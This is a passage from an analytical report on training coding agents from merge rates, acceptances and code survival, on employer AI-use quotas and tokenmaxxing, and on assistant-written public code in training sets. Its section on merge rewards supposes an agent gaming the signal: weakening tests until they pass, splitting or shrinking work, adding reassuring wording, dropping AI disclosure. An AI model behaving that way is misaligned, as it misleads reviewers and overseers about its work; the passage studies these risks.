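A pull request reviewer can notice problems that a retention check misses. For example, a reviewer might well question the version of `average_order` that hides errors by returning 0. Reviewers also judge a complete change, usually with a description of its purpose and often after the project's automated tests have run. The merge rate (merged pull requests divided by pull requests opened) therefore looks like a better measure of a coding agent than whether someone pressed a key to accept a few lines.

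### One late verdict on many decisions

Merges are much rarer than keypresses. Wang and colleagues, who trained the critic described earlier, split 38,241 real conversations with coding agents into 151,837 segments. Each segment ran from a user's request until the agent reported that it had finished. They had a pull request outcome for only 6% of the segments.

Merges and rejections also arrive at different speeds. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, timed both for five agents in popular GitHub projects. The median merge of a pull request from Devin took 2.2 hours, while the median rejection took 94 hours. Suppose a vendor updates such an agent every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, and by then has received 60% of the merges and 20% of the rejections. Out of 100 pull requests that will end in 49 merges and 48 rejections, it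 has seen 29 merges and 10 rejections. The merge rate looks like 75% but will end up at about 50%. Copilot's merge rate would look too low, because its rejections came faster than its merges (4.6 hours against 17.2). Waiting for every outcome removes this bias, but the vendor then trains on reactions to an old version of the agent.

A merge is also a single verdict on many decisions. Suppose Nadia's agent makes 40 choices while building a refunds page, and one of them is an insecure database query. Her colleague merges the page, and a reward of 1 makes all 40 choices more likely. If he had rejected it because of a confusing layout, training would have discouraged 39 choices that had nothing to do with the layout. Over thousands of pull requests these errors partly cancel out, since choices that reviewers dislike appear more often in rejected changes. But an insecure query that reviewers overlook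 appears about equally often in merged and rejected changes, so more of this data won't teach the agent to avoid it.

### Merge rates in public projects

Most of what researchers know about agents' merge rates comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built by searching GitHub for the traces agents leave, such as bot accounts and branch names. The first edition contains 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories and ends on 22 June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the second edition, which contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and ends on 1 August 2025.

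The published merge rates come from smaller samples of pull requests from popular projects, selected by their number of GitHub stars (users' bookmarks). For the first edition, Li and colleagues used 7,122 pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) used 33,596 from the second edition, all from projects with more than 100 stars. The middle column of this table shows the first sample's rates recalculated without the pull requests that were still open.

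| Author | To June 2025 | To June 2025, without open pull requests | To August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65% | 75% | 83% |
| Cursor | 51% | 71% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 59% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Copilot | 38% | 54% | 43% |
| People | 77% | 83% | not reported |

Merge rates also vary by task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes and 79% of changes to the automatic build and test system, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make code faster.

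*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 567 Claude Code pull requests collected from 157 projects between February and April 2025. It compares each developer's agent-assisted pull requests with others the same developer opened in the same project without the agent. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

Published merge rates for Claude Code from the same year are 53%, 59% and 84%. Watanabe and colleagues left out open pull requests, which raises their rate. They also left out 176 pull requests because they couldn't find enough comparable work by the same developer. That probably removed many newcomers, whose changes maintainers may treat more cautiously.

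All these figures describe agents from 2025. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) cites a newer edition of the dataset, AIDev-2.7M. But newer data won't make the rates comparable unless researchers also account for differences in how people use each agent.

### When the agent with the higher rate finishes less work

Suppose agent A and agent B each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A opens a pull request for every attempt, and reviewers merge 60, so its merge rate is 60%. Agent B shows its work to the user first. The user discards 35 attempts in private and opens pull requests for the other 65. Reviewers merge 55 of those, so agent B's merge rate is 55/65, or 85%, although it had five fewer pull requests merged than agent A.

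Copilot and Codex differ in this way. When a user assigns Copilot an issue (a written report of a bug or a request), it opens a draft pull request, so even failed attempts are public. A Codex user can revise the work privately and open a pull request only when satisfied. Some of the gap between Codex's 83% and Copilot's 43% must come from this difference, but the public data can't show how much because it doesn't include the attempts that Codex users discarded.

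The treatment of open pull requests can also change the ranking. In the first AIDev sample, Devin is 11 points ahead of Copilot if open pull requests count as failures and 4 points behind if they are excluded. Nearly 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open when the data ended, compared with under 3% of Devin's.

Even the comparison between tasks is misleading, because the gap in merge rates comes from which agents opened the pull requests. Ehsani and colleagues' figures give a merge rate of about 71% for new features and 64% for bug fixes, which makes fixes look harder. But Codex, Cursor and Copilot each had a higher merge rate for fixes than for features, Claude Code's was the same for both, and only Devin's was lower. The overall rate is lower for fixes because Copilot and Devin, whose rates were low for most kinds of work, opened 40% of the fixes but only 25% of the features. If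 each agent had opened the same share of both, the gap would have disappeared.

Differences in the mix of tasks can also make one agent look better than another when they are equally good. Suppose two agents both have a merge rate of 84% for documentation and 55% for performance work. If one receives four documentation tasks for every performance task and the other receives the reverse, their overall merge rates will be 78% and 61%.

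### Merges without an independent reviewer

A merge reflects a second opinion only if someone other than the submitter reviewed the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter also merged 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6% of people's. A developer who merges her own agent's work may have read it carefully, or she may have barely looked at it.

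*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined the 33,596 pull requests in the second AIDev sample and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Most of the others had reviews only from other agents. People left reviews on 5,350, or about 16%. Maintainers can read code without leaving a comment, so the share that a person checked is probably higher.

Automated reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. In the first AIDev sample, GitHub's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews of Copilot's pull requests. If GitHub rewarded Copilot for merges, part of the reward could depend on one GitHub model's review of another's work.

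Developers may have become more likely to review agents' pull requests since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without a review in its sample fell from more than 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests by people. Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. A merged bug fix is therefore better evidence that someone approved the change than a merged test is.

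### Rejections that say little about the code

If a vendor rewards merges, it also has to decide what a rejection is worth. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests to find out why each had failed. They could no longer open 38 of them, and sorted the rest as follows:

- 228 had no meaningful human response
- 142 duplicated other work
- 99 failed automated checks
- 34 contained incorrect or incomplete code
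- 59 had other problems, such as an unwanted feature or the wrong branch

Only 133 of the 562, or 24%, failed because of checks or faults in the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed a somewhat higher share, 35.7% of 353 rejections, to visible failures by the agent. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, and the rest came with no explanation. Agent failures accounted for 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's, so treating every rejection as a failure would have been more unfair to Devin's code than to Codex's.

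Developers changed 45% of the merged Claude Code pull requests in Watanabe and colleagues' sample before merging them, often to fix bugs. A reward of 1 for each merge would give the agent credit for those fixes.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed the tests

Companies usually reward agents for passing tests, so merges would be most useful if they reflected something the tests leave out. METR investigated this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, an agent tries to fix an old issue in a real project, and tests then check its patch. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from models.

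METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. These adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

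Some of the refused patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke existing code or didn't solve the issue, even though they passed every test. Claude 4 Opus produced barely more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mostly, patches that had failed the tests now passed them but had poor code quality. A training reward based on the tests would have shown a large improvement.

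This supports using maintainers' judgments as well as tests. But those judgments are noisy. In the same study, maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once merged. On average, they rated those patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the objections must have been small.

Noise makes progress expensive to detect. Suppose maintainers merge 68% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, and a new model raises the share of good patches from 50% to 60%. The merge rate rises from

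0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 20% = 44%

to

0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 20% = 48.8%.

Because reviewers make mistakes, an improvement of 10 points appears as less than 5. A vendor would need about 1,700 pull requests from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 390 if reviewers were perfect.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas people normally revise their work after a review. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without the automated checks they normally use. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that tests and maintainers' reviews can't replace each other, because tests miss bad design and maintainers disagree.

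Test results and maintainers' approval are both weak indicators of how code will fare later. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge gives little indication of the code's later quality. Studying security also requires reviews and other records that a list of merges doesn't contain. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) could use only the smaller AIDev sample because the full dataset often lacks those records.

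### Merged patches as an answer key

SWE-RL, a training method from 2025, trains a version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on old software problems. The model proposes a solution to each problem, and its reward depends on how closely that solution resembles the one developers merged. Because the method doesn't need to run any code, the model can learn from projects whose tests are missing or no longer work.

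A standard way to measure the similarity of two texts is

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts.

Suppose the merged patch and the model's patch each have 200 characters. If 160 of them match, the similarity is 320/400, or 0.80.

This measure can score wrong code higher than correct code. If the model copies the merged patch but writes `<` instead of `>`, 199 of 200 characters match and the similarity is 0.995. A correct patch that uses another method might share only 60 characters and score 0.30. Patches that resemble the right answer are still more likely to be right on average, so a model can learn from this reward. But it will also learn to reproduce flaws that reviewers missed. If the shop had merged the insecure order lookup, an exact copy would score 1 and the safe version would score less.

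SWE-RL solves the problem of stale data, since it can score whatever the current model writes. However, no maintainer sees the model's patch. The reward measures agreement with a past decision about someone else's code, so SWE-RL doesn't train an agent on whether people merge its work.

### Live merges in training

The closest documented example is the critic by Wang and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent. They trained the critic partly on real outcomes and used its scores to select good sessions as training examples, but they didn't reward an agent directly for each merge.

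They also tried a more precise label than the merge, called code survival. It is the share of the lines from one segment that remain in the final version of the pull request:

survival = lines still present in the final version / lines written in the segment.

Suppose Nadia's agent writes 100 lines. She asks for a different design, and in the next segment the agent replaces 70 of those lines with 90 new ones. Her colleague merges the result. A label based on the merge counts both segments as successes, whereas survival is 0.30 for the first segment and 1 for the second.

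Only 4% of segments had a survival label, while 6% had a merge label, but critics trained on survival were consistently better at telling successful segments from unsuccessful ones. Critics trained only on benchmark results predicted real outcomes no better than chance. Real outcomes therefore provided information that the benchmarks lacked, and the critic learned more from them when each label referred to a specific piece of work.

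No vendor appears to have published an account of rewarding an agent directly for live merges, though it would be fairly easy to try. GitHub runs Copilot and hosts many of its pull requests, and anyone can collect public merges by searching for agents' branch names, as Li and colleagues did. But a company's ability to collect this signal is not evidence that it trains on it, and Cursor's published measures of Composer use retained edits and users' messages.

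### What an agent might learn from a reward for merges

Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files. An agent rewarded for merges would therefore have an incentive to make smaller changes. Smaller changes can be good for a project. One maintainer in their sample complained that a pull request was "a LOT to review" and asked for smaller ones.

However, the reward can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose reviewers merge a 300-line change half the time, and would merge each of three 100-line pieces 75% of the time. If every merge earns 1, splitting the change more than quadruples the expected reward, from 0.5 to 2.25, but raises the expected amount of merged code only from 150 lines to 225. An agent could also shrink a change by doing less of the job. If asked to add currencies to the whole shop, it might update only the page that Nadia mentioned.

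Rewarding merges also gives agents an incentive to pass automated checks. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. At that rate, if a pull request had a 70% chance of being merged with no failed checks, it would have about a 59% chance with three. An agent could recover those 11 points by fixing the code or by weakening tests until they pass. Cursor's article on Composer gives a similar example, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to improve its complexity score.

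An agent also writes the description that reviewers read. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, the median description was 355 words with Claude Code and 56 without it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that features of agents' descriptions are associated with merges. This may be because good work is easier to describe, but training with a policy gradient will reinforce any wording that itself makes a merge more likely. It applies the reward to everything the agent wrote, so a reassuring sentence in the description becomes more likely along with the code. If confident wording raised the chance of a merge from 60% to 66%, the agent could get 10% more reward without changing the code.

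Nobody has shown that training on merges produces these habits. A vendor could measure the effect of wording by showing randomly chosen reviewers different descriptions of the same patches. To test the effect of training, it would have to train one copy of an agent on merges, give the same tasks to that copy and one without the training, and compare the size, completeness and security of their work.

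### How maintainers' rules change the signal

Open-source maintainers have started to set rules for agents' contributions, partly because reviewing these contributions takes so much time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. Projects with such policies also tend to have more disclosure and longer discussions during review.

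More careful review makes each merge stronger evidence of quality. Disclosure helps researchers too, because datasets such as AIDev can include only contributions that show some sign of an agent. But if a person has to check and correct the code before opening a pull request, the merge rate will rise for the same reason as agent B's. The vendor may not see the discarded attempts or the person's corrections.

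Strict rules can also change which projects remain in the data. Suppose an agent opens 50 pull requests in demanding projects, which merge 40%, and 50 in lenient ones, which merge 90%. Its overall merge rate is 65%. If the demanding projects stop accepting agents' work, the rate rises to 90% even though the agent hasn't changed, and the vendor loses the reviews that were hardest to pass.

Rewarding merges could train an agent to break a disclosure rule. If reviewers merge 70% of changes that don't mention AI and 60% of equally good changes that do, an agent that writes its own descriptions will get more reward by leaving the disclosure out. A vendor can prevent this by having its software add the disclosure automatically, so the model can't leave it out.

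## When employers require developers to use assistants

A vendor that trains on acceptances, retained code or merges has to assume that developers use its assistant because they expect it to help. Since 2025, many software companies have given their staff other reasons to use one, such as keeping their jobs or impressing a manager.

### What employers have asked for

In April 2025, Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*). Before hiring, teams had to show that AI couldn't do the work.

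Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, bought Copilot and Cursor licences for every engineer and told them all to get started by the end of the week. He called those who hadn't to a Saturday meeting and fired some who had no good excuse, Fortune (2025) reported. Shibu (2025), in *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools*, reported that AI wrote 33% of Coinbase's new code in August 2025 and that the company's goal was 50% by the end of September. When Coinbase cut 14% of its staff in May 2026, Armstrong was still praising how quickly engineers could finish work with AI, according to Fortune (2026).

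In June 2025, Julia Liuson, who runs Microsoft's developer division, emailed managers that using AI was "no longer optional". Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, reports that she told them to take AI use into account when assessing staff. HR Grapevine (2025) adds that Microsoft was considering a formal measure for the following year. By August 2026, however, internal guidance asked engineers to focus on results for customers instead of maximizing their use of AI, according to Business Standard's *Beyond tokenmaxxing*.

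"Tokenmaxxing" means inflating token consumption to look productive. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). It came down in April 2026 after press reports. The leaderboard was unofficial, but Meta's review guidelines also mentioned AI use until September. The company then told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026). Meta calls this a clarification and maintains that it has always judged people by their contributions, but some employees remember it differently.

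Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, scored developers on their activity in Kiro, the company's coding platform. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. It closed the ranking in May 2026, and heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* describes a replacement called "normalised deployments", which is supposed to capture regular use of AI for meaningful code. Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that a memo Amazon published on 27 October calls token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures, although managers may still consider some of them alongside other evidence. The memo also says that engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI have made a finding and should not be seen as failing.

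Withdrawing a target doesn't necessarily remove the pressure. Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching, according to Fortune (2026). Other companies have kept their targets or replaced them with limits. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) notes that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending on tokens. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Uber, Meta and AT&T were all capping employees' use. A cap can distort the data too, since a developer near her limit may abandon a session that was going well.

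### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied a company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate, which gave the engineers twelve months to double their productivity with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers, whose lead author also led the study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

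| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times at April's level of AI use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. They think these methods understate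 an effect that grows with use.

The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, which they describe as roughly steady, but there were twice as many pull requests. As a result, the number of unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about 1.9 a month to about 6.6, though some of the later ones may just have been waiting for a decision.

Pull requests that undo an earlier change, called reverts, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they reveal little about hidden flaws, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting the code, and people were reading less of it.

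The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by sending more changes to automated reviewers. The table implies that the number of pull requests with a written human comment barely changed, from about 8 per developer per month (39% of 21.2) to about 9 (21% of 44.3). A vendor training an agent on this company's merges would have twice as many rewards per developer but hardly any more human criticism.

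He et al. treat the gain as roughly the most a company could expect, because they chose an unusually favourable setting. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, and it paid for tools without limiting their use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company also had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank with twenty-year-old code and a fixed budget should expect a smaller gain, though better models could raise the limit for everyone.

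### What a quota does to an acceptance log

In an invented example, a developer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 30, of which 27 are good. Her employer then tells her to accept 45% of suggestions, so she accepts another 15 that she would otherwise have rejected. On average, 4.5 of those are good.

| | Without the quota | With the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | 30 | 45 |
| Good ones among them | 27 | 31.5 |
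| Good share | 90% | 70% |
| Bad suggestions that earn a reward | 3 | 13.5 |

The acceptance rate has risen by half although the assistant hasn't changed, and a model trained on these logs learns from the second column.

The damage also depends on the suggestions she rejects. Suppose she picks the extra 15 at random from the 70 she didn't want. If 30% of those 70 are good, the original 100 contained 48 good suggestions and 52 bad ones. The quota then raises her acceptance rate from 56% to 66% for good suggestions and from 6% to 26% for bad ones. Good code was 50 percentage points more likely than bad code to earn a reward, and is now 40 points more likely, so training still favors good code, but a fifth less strongly.

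The quota has a worse effect on whether the model learns to stay silent. With Cursor's illustrative penalty of 0.25 per suggestion, a bad suggestion had an expected reward of 0.06 − 0.25 = −0.19 before the quota, so the model would learn to withhold it. Under the quota, the expected reward is 0.26 − 0.25 = +0.01, so training slightly favors showing it.

Data from other users can reduce the problem. If only a tenth of the training data came from developers with such a quota, the average acceptance rate for bad suggestions would be about 8%, and the model would still learn to withhold them. A model trained only on one company's staff has no data from other users to offset the quota's effect.

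The companies above set targets for use, tokens, AI-written code or pull requests, not for acceptance rates. An employer could easily set one, though. The logs that the "2×" company gave to He and colleagues included each developer's acceptance rate for every month. The targets that employers do set would probably distort different parts of the data:

| What the employer counts | Easy way to raise it | What becomes unreliable |
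|---|---|---|
| Weekly use | Ask a trivial question | Prompts and the number of active users |
| Share of AI-written code | Accept long suggestions and leave them in | Acceptance, retained characters, ratio of completed code |
| Tokens | Leave an agent running | Agent sessions and users' reactions to them |
| Merged pull requests | Split changes, or approve a colleague's unread | Merge rate and reviewers' comments |

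Checking whether developers keep the code they accept helps in some of these cases. If a developer accepts a suggestion only to raise her count and then deletes it, a reward for retained code would not include that suggestion. But if her employer counts AI-written lines in the finished code, she has a reason to keep mediocre suggestions, so retention becomes unreliable too.

### How common is gaming?

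Most of the evidence about software developers comes from anecdotes. *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, published by The Decoder, relays a report that some Meta staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The Decoder also reports that some Amazon workers gave agents pointless tasks. Several told 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. These accounts show that gaming happened, but not how common it was. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed such reports and concluded that they "remain anecdotal".

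The clearest measurement comes from outside programming. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 office, sales and research staff to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. The company fined staff who repeatedly missed the quota 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The researchers could read every query. They used a language model to decide whether each one concerned work, and checked the model's decisions against human judgments.

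The researchers found that 31% of queries were off-task or exact repeats. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220, with a rush towards the end of each month. The company later cut the target to 100. Because headquarters announced this in an informal memo, some branches adopted it at once and others kept the old target for months, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

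In branches that switched, employees sent 29 fewer queries a month on average, a drop of 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales rose by 7% among the salespeople whose results the researchers could see. The branches didn't switch at random, although their trends before the change were similar. The study also compares a high target with a lower one, so it can't show what would have happened with no target.

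He and his colleagues looked for gaming at the "2×" company and found little. Developers who wanted to inflate their counts would have split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median size nearly doubled. Output rose when each developer started using AI, and hardly at all on the date of the mandate. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how useful the additional code was, and an agent can make a pull request longer without making it more useful.

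Token counts appear to be a particularly poor target, even when nobody cheats. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, users at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. Some of the extra tokens may have gone to useful work that doesn't produce commits. In a separate company survey, technical staff said in 89% of their assessments of an agent that they had used it that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning.

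*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) tested simulated users who were told to use as many tokens as they could while solving SWE-bench problems. Success rose at first, then levelled off or fell as the interactions grew longer. Real developers' sessions showed a similar pattern, but some of those sessions were probably long because the task was hard.

### Can the distortion reach a model?

Many developers with these targets use business accounts, which GitHub and Anthropic exclude from training by default. A quota at a bank may therefore add many meaningless acceptances to the bank's dashboards without affecting the next version of Copilot.

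Microsoft's own staff are the most visible exception, since GitHub began training on their Copilot sessions in the year before March 2026. Liuson's email went out in June 2025, so some of that data may well come from people whose managers were considering their AI use, though GitHub doesn't say which divisions contributed. Liuson also asked for use, not acceptance, so a developer could comply while rejecting every bad suggestion. Still, social pressure to like the company's own product could have contributed to the higher acceptance rates GitHub reported.

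Companies that train their own models face a greater risk, because all their data comes from people with the same target. The medical-device company had fine-tuned its assistant on internal documents, not on queries. If it had used the query logs from the months with the higher target, nearly a third of the examples would have been repeated or off-task. Amazon makes Kiro and could train on its developers' sessions, but it is unclear from the reports on KiroRank whether it does.

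Quotas can also influence models through purchasing decisions. Suppose a company tries two assistants, and without a quota its developers would accept 30% of suggestions from one and 20% from the other. If everyone has to reach 45% and stops there, as the medical-device staff stopped near 200 queries, the two assistants will have the same acceptance rate. The company might then buy the cheaper or better-known one, or renew a licence because usage is high. Its choice affects which vendor can afford to train the next model, even if the vendor never sees the company's code.

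### What a mandate can add

Some people won't try a new tool until they have to. At the medical-device company, only 14.8% of staff queried the assistant in the month before the mandate. Another 31.2% tried it in the first month of the mandate and 9.1% in the second, so more than half had used it by then. Many of their queries were junk, but the number of useful ones didn't fall noticeably when the company halved the target.

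The benefits may also take months to appear. At the "2×" company, output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and reached twice its earlier level only after about nine months. A developer working to a deadline might reasonably give up before then, whereas an employer can pay for the time to learn. The researchers caution that productive developers also tend to use AI more, so practice may not explain the whole increase. They also cite interview research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which companies raise their expectations without allowing time to build skill and so undermine the gains they wanted.

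For training, the best argument for a mandate is that developers who volunteer to use an assistant are unusual. At the "2×" company, early adopters opened far more pull requests than their colleagues even before using AI. A vendor that trains only on volunteers' choices learns what suits them, and may get little data from developers who avoided the assistant because they distrusted its code.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that enthusiasts accept half of all correct suggestions and half of those with a particular hidden flaw, because they read quickly. Sceptics accept 40% of the correct ones and only 10% of the flawed ones. With enthusiasts alone, the average reward is 0.50 for both kinds of code, so training does not discourage the flaw. If a mandate brings in an equal number of sceptics, and both groups see the same number of suggestions, the average falls to 0.45 for correct code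 and 0.30 for flawed code, so training favours the correct code. The benefit disappears if the employer also tells the sceptics how much to accept. Requiring everyone to try the assistant for a few months, with no target for tokens or accepted code, would add the sceptics' judgment to the training data without giving them a reason to override it.

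## Assistant-written public code as training data

An employer's quota can affect other companies' models even if no vendor trains on that employer's sessions, because code in a public repository can end up in anyone's training set, whatever the developer's reason for accepting it.

### From Nadia's file to a training set

Suppose the shop's repository is public and Nadia commits the insecure order lookup. The table shows the steps from her commit to the next model's training. The filters in the later rows are typical, but each team chooses its own.

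| Stage | What disappears | What happens to the order lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Rejected suggestions, and the record of which lines the assistant wrote | It stays, under Nadia's name |
| Review and merge | Changes that reviewers or automated checks refuse | It stays, because it works |
| Publication | Everything in private repositories | It stays, because this repository is public |
| Crawl | Reviewers' comments, test results and any later repair | The dataset gets that day's version |
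| Filtering | Files with unsuitable licences, passwords, machine-made lists | It stays, because it is short, tidy Python |
| De-duplication | Extra copies of the same file | One copy stays |
| Training | The files themselves | The model becomes slightly more likely to join a visitor's text onto a database command |

Publication probably removes the most code, since private repositories held around 82% of the source code on GitHub in 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"*. No stage removes the lookup for being insecure unless a reviewer notices the flaw or the builders add a security scan. The crawl can even preserve a flaw that the shop has since fixed.

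De-duplication needs a closer look, because it treats two kinds of repetition differently. To find near-copies, a program can split each file into short runs of words and compare the two sets:

similarity = runs found in both files / runs found in either file.

If someone copies the shop's repository and edits it slightly, the two order files might share 190 runs and have 10 each of their own. Their similarity is 190/210, or 0.90, and a builder with a cut-off of 0.85 keeps only one. If developers at 500 unrelated shops accept the same two-line lookup, each in a file with 300 runs, any two of those files might share 10 runs. Their similarity is then 10/590, or 0.02, so all 500 files stay. De-duplication by file therefore removes copied projects but keeps the lines that an assistant suggested to many people. The nearly identical insecure passages that *AI Code in the Wild* found in unrelated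 projects could survive in the same way.

GitHub has described one such dataset, a curated and de-duplicated collection of public and internal code from nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages. Before fine-tuning its 2025 completion model, GitHub trained it on this collection in an intermediate stage called mid-training, to teach it recent programming interfaces and syntax. The training tasks were predicting the next piece of text, filling gaps in a file, and matching functions with their descriptions. If the collection included Nadia's file, a gap-filling exercise might hide the line that builds the query and train the model to reproduce it, including its security hole.

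In its account, GitHub doesn't say how much of the collection assistants wrote or mention a security check. It says the engineers wanted "modern, idiomatic" code, which is sensible because a model trained mostly on old code will suggest outdated functions. But recent code also comes from the years in which developers had assistants.

### How much public code do assistants write?

The best-known estimate comes from Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*. They examined more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers and estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. An earlier version, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), used data up to December 2024 and gave these figures by country:

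| Country | Python functions by AI, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

To build their detector, the researchers collected 4,000 Python functions written by people, including many from 2018, before capable assistants existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description, so each human-written function was paired with a model-written one that did the same job. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and applied it only to functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines.

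A classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the researchers corrected for them:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

If the classifier flags 90% of AI functions and 8% of human ones, and it flags 32% of all functions in a sample, the corrected AI share is (0.32 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or 29%. This correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in the sample as in the test set. If programmers have started to write more like their assistants, and the classifier now flags 15% of human functions, the same 32% implies an AI share of only 23%. The classifier was also trained on AI functions that models had written whole, so it may miss those that developers edited heavily.

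Agents sometimes leave explicit marks, such as an account name or a line at the end of a commit message crediting the agent as co-author. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, counted commits that agents had signed in established projects. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) samples public pull requests, while *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual survey, covers the whole site. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) summarizes the Octoverse figures in Japanese.

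| What was counted | Where and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits signed by five agents | 1,226 established public projects, June 2025 to August 2026 | About 6% | Horikawa and colleagues |
| Commits with an agent's mark | Projects with at least one such commit, March 2026 | 6.7%, up from 1.6% in December | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Pull requests with an agent's mark | Sample of public GitHub, to 27 September 2026 | 32.5% | Amplifying |
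| Pull requests that began as an agent's draft | GitHub, September 2026 | Over 40% | @IT |

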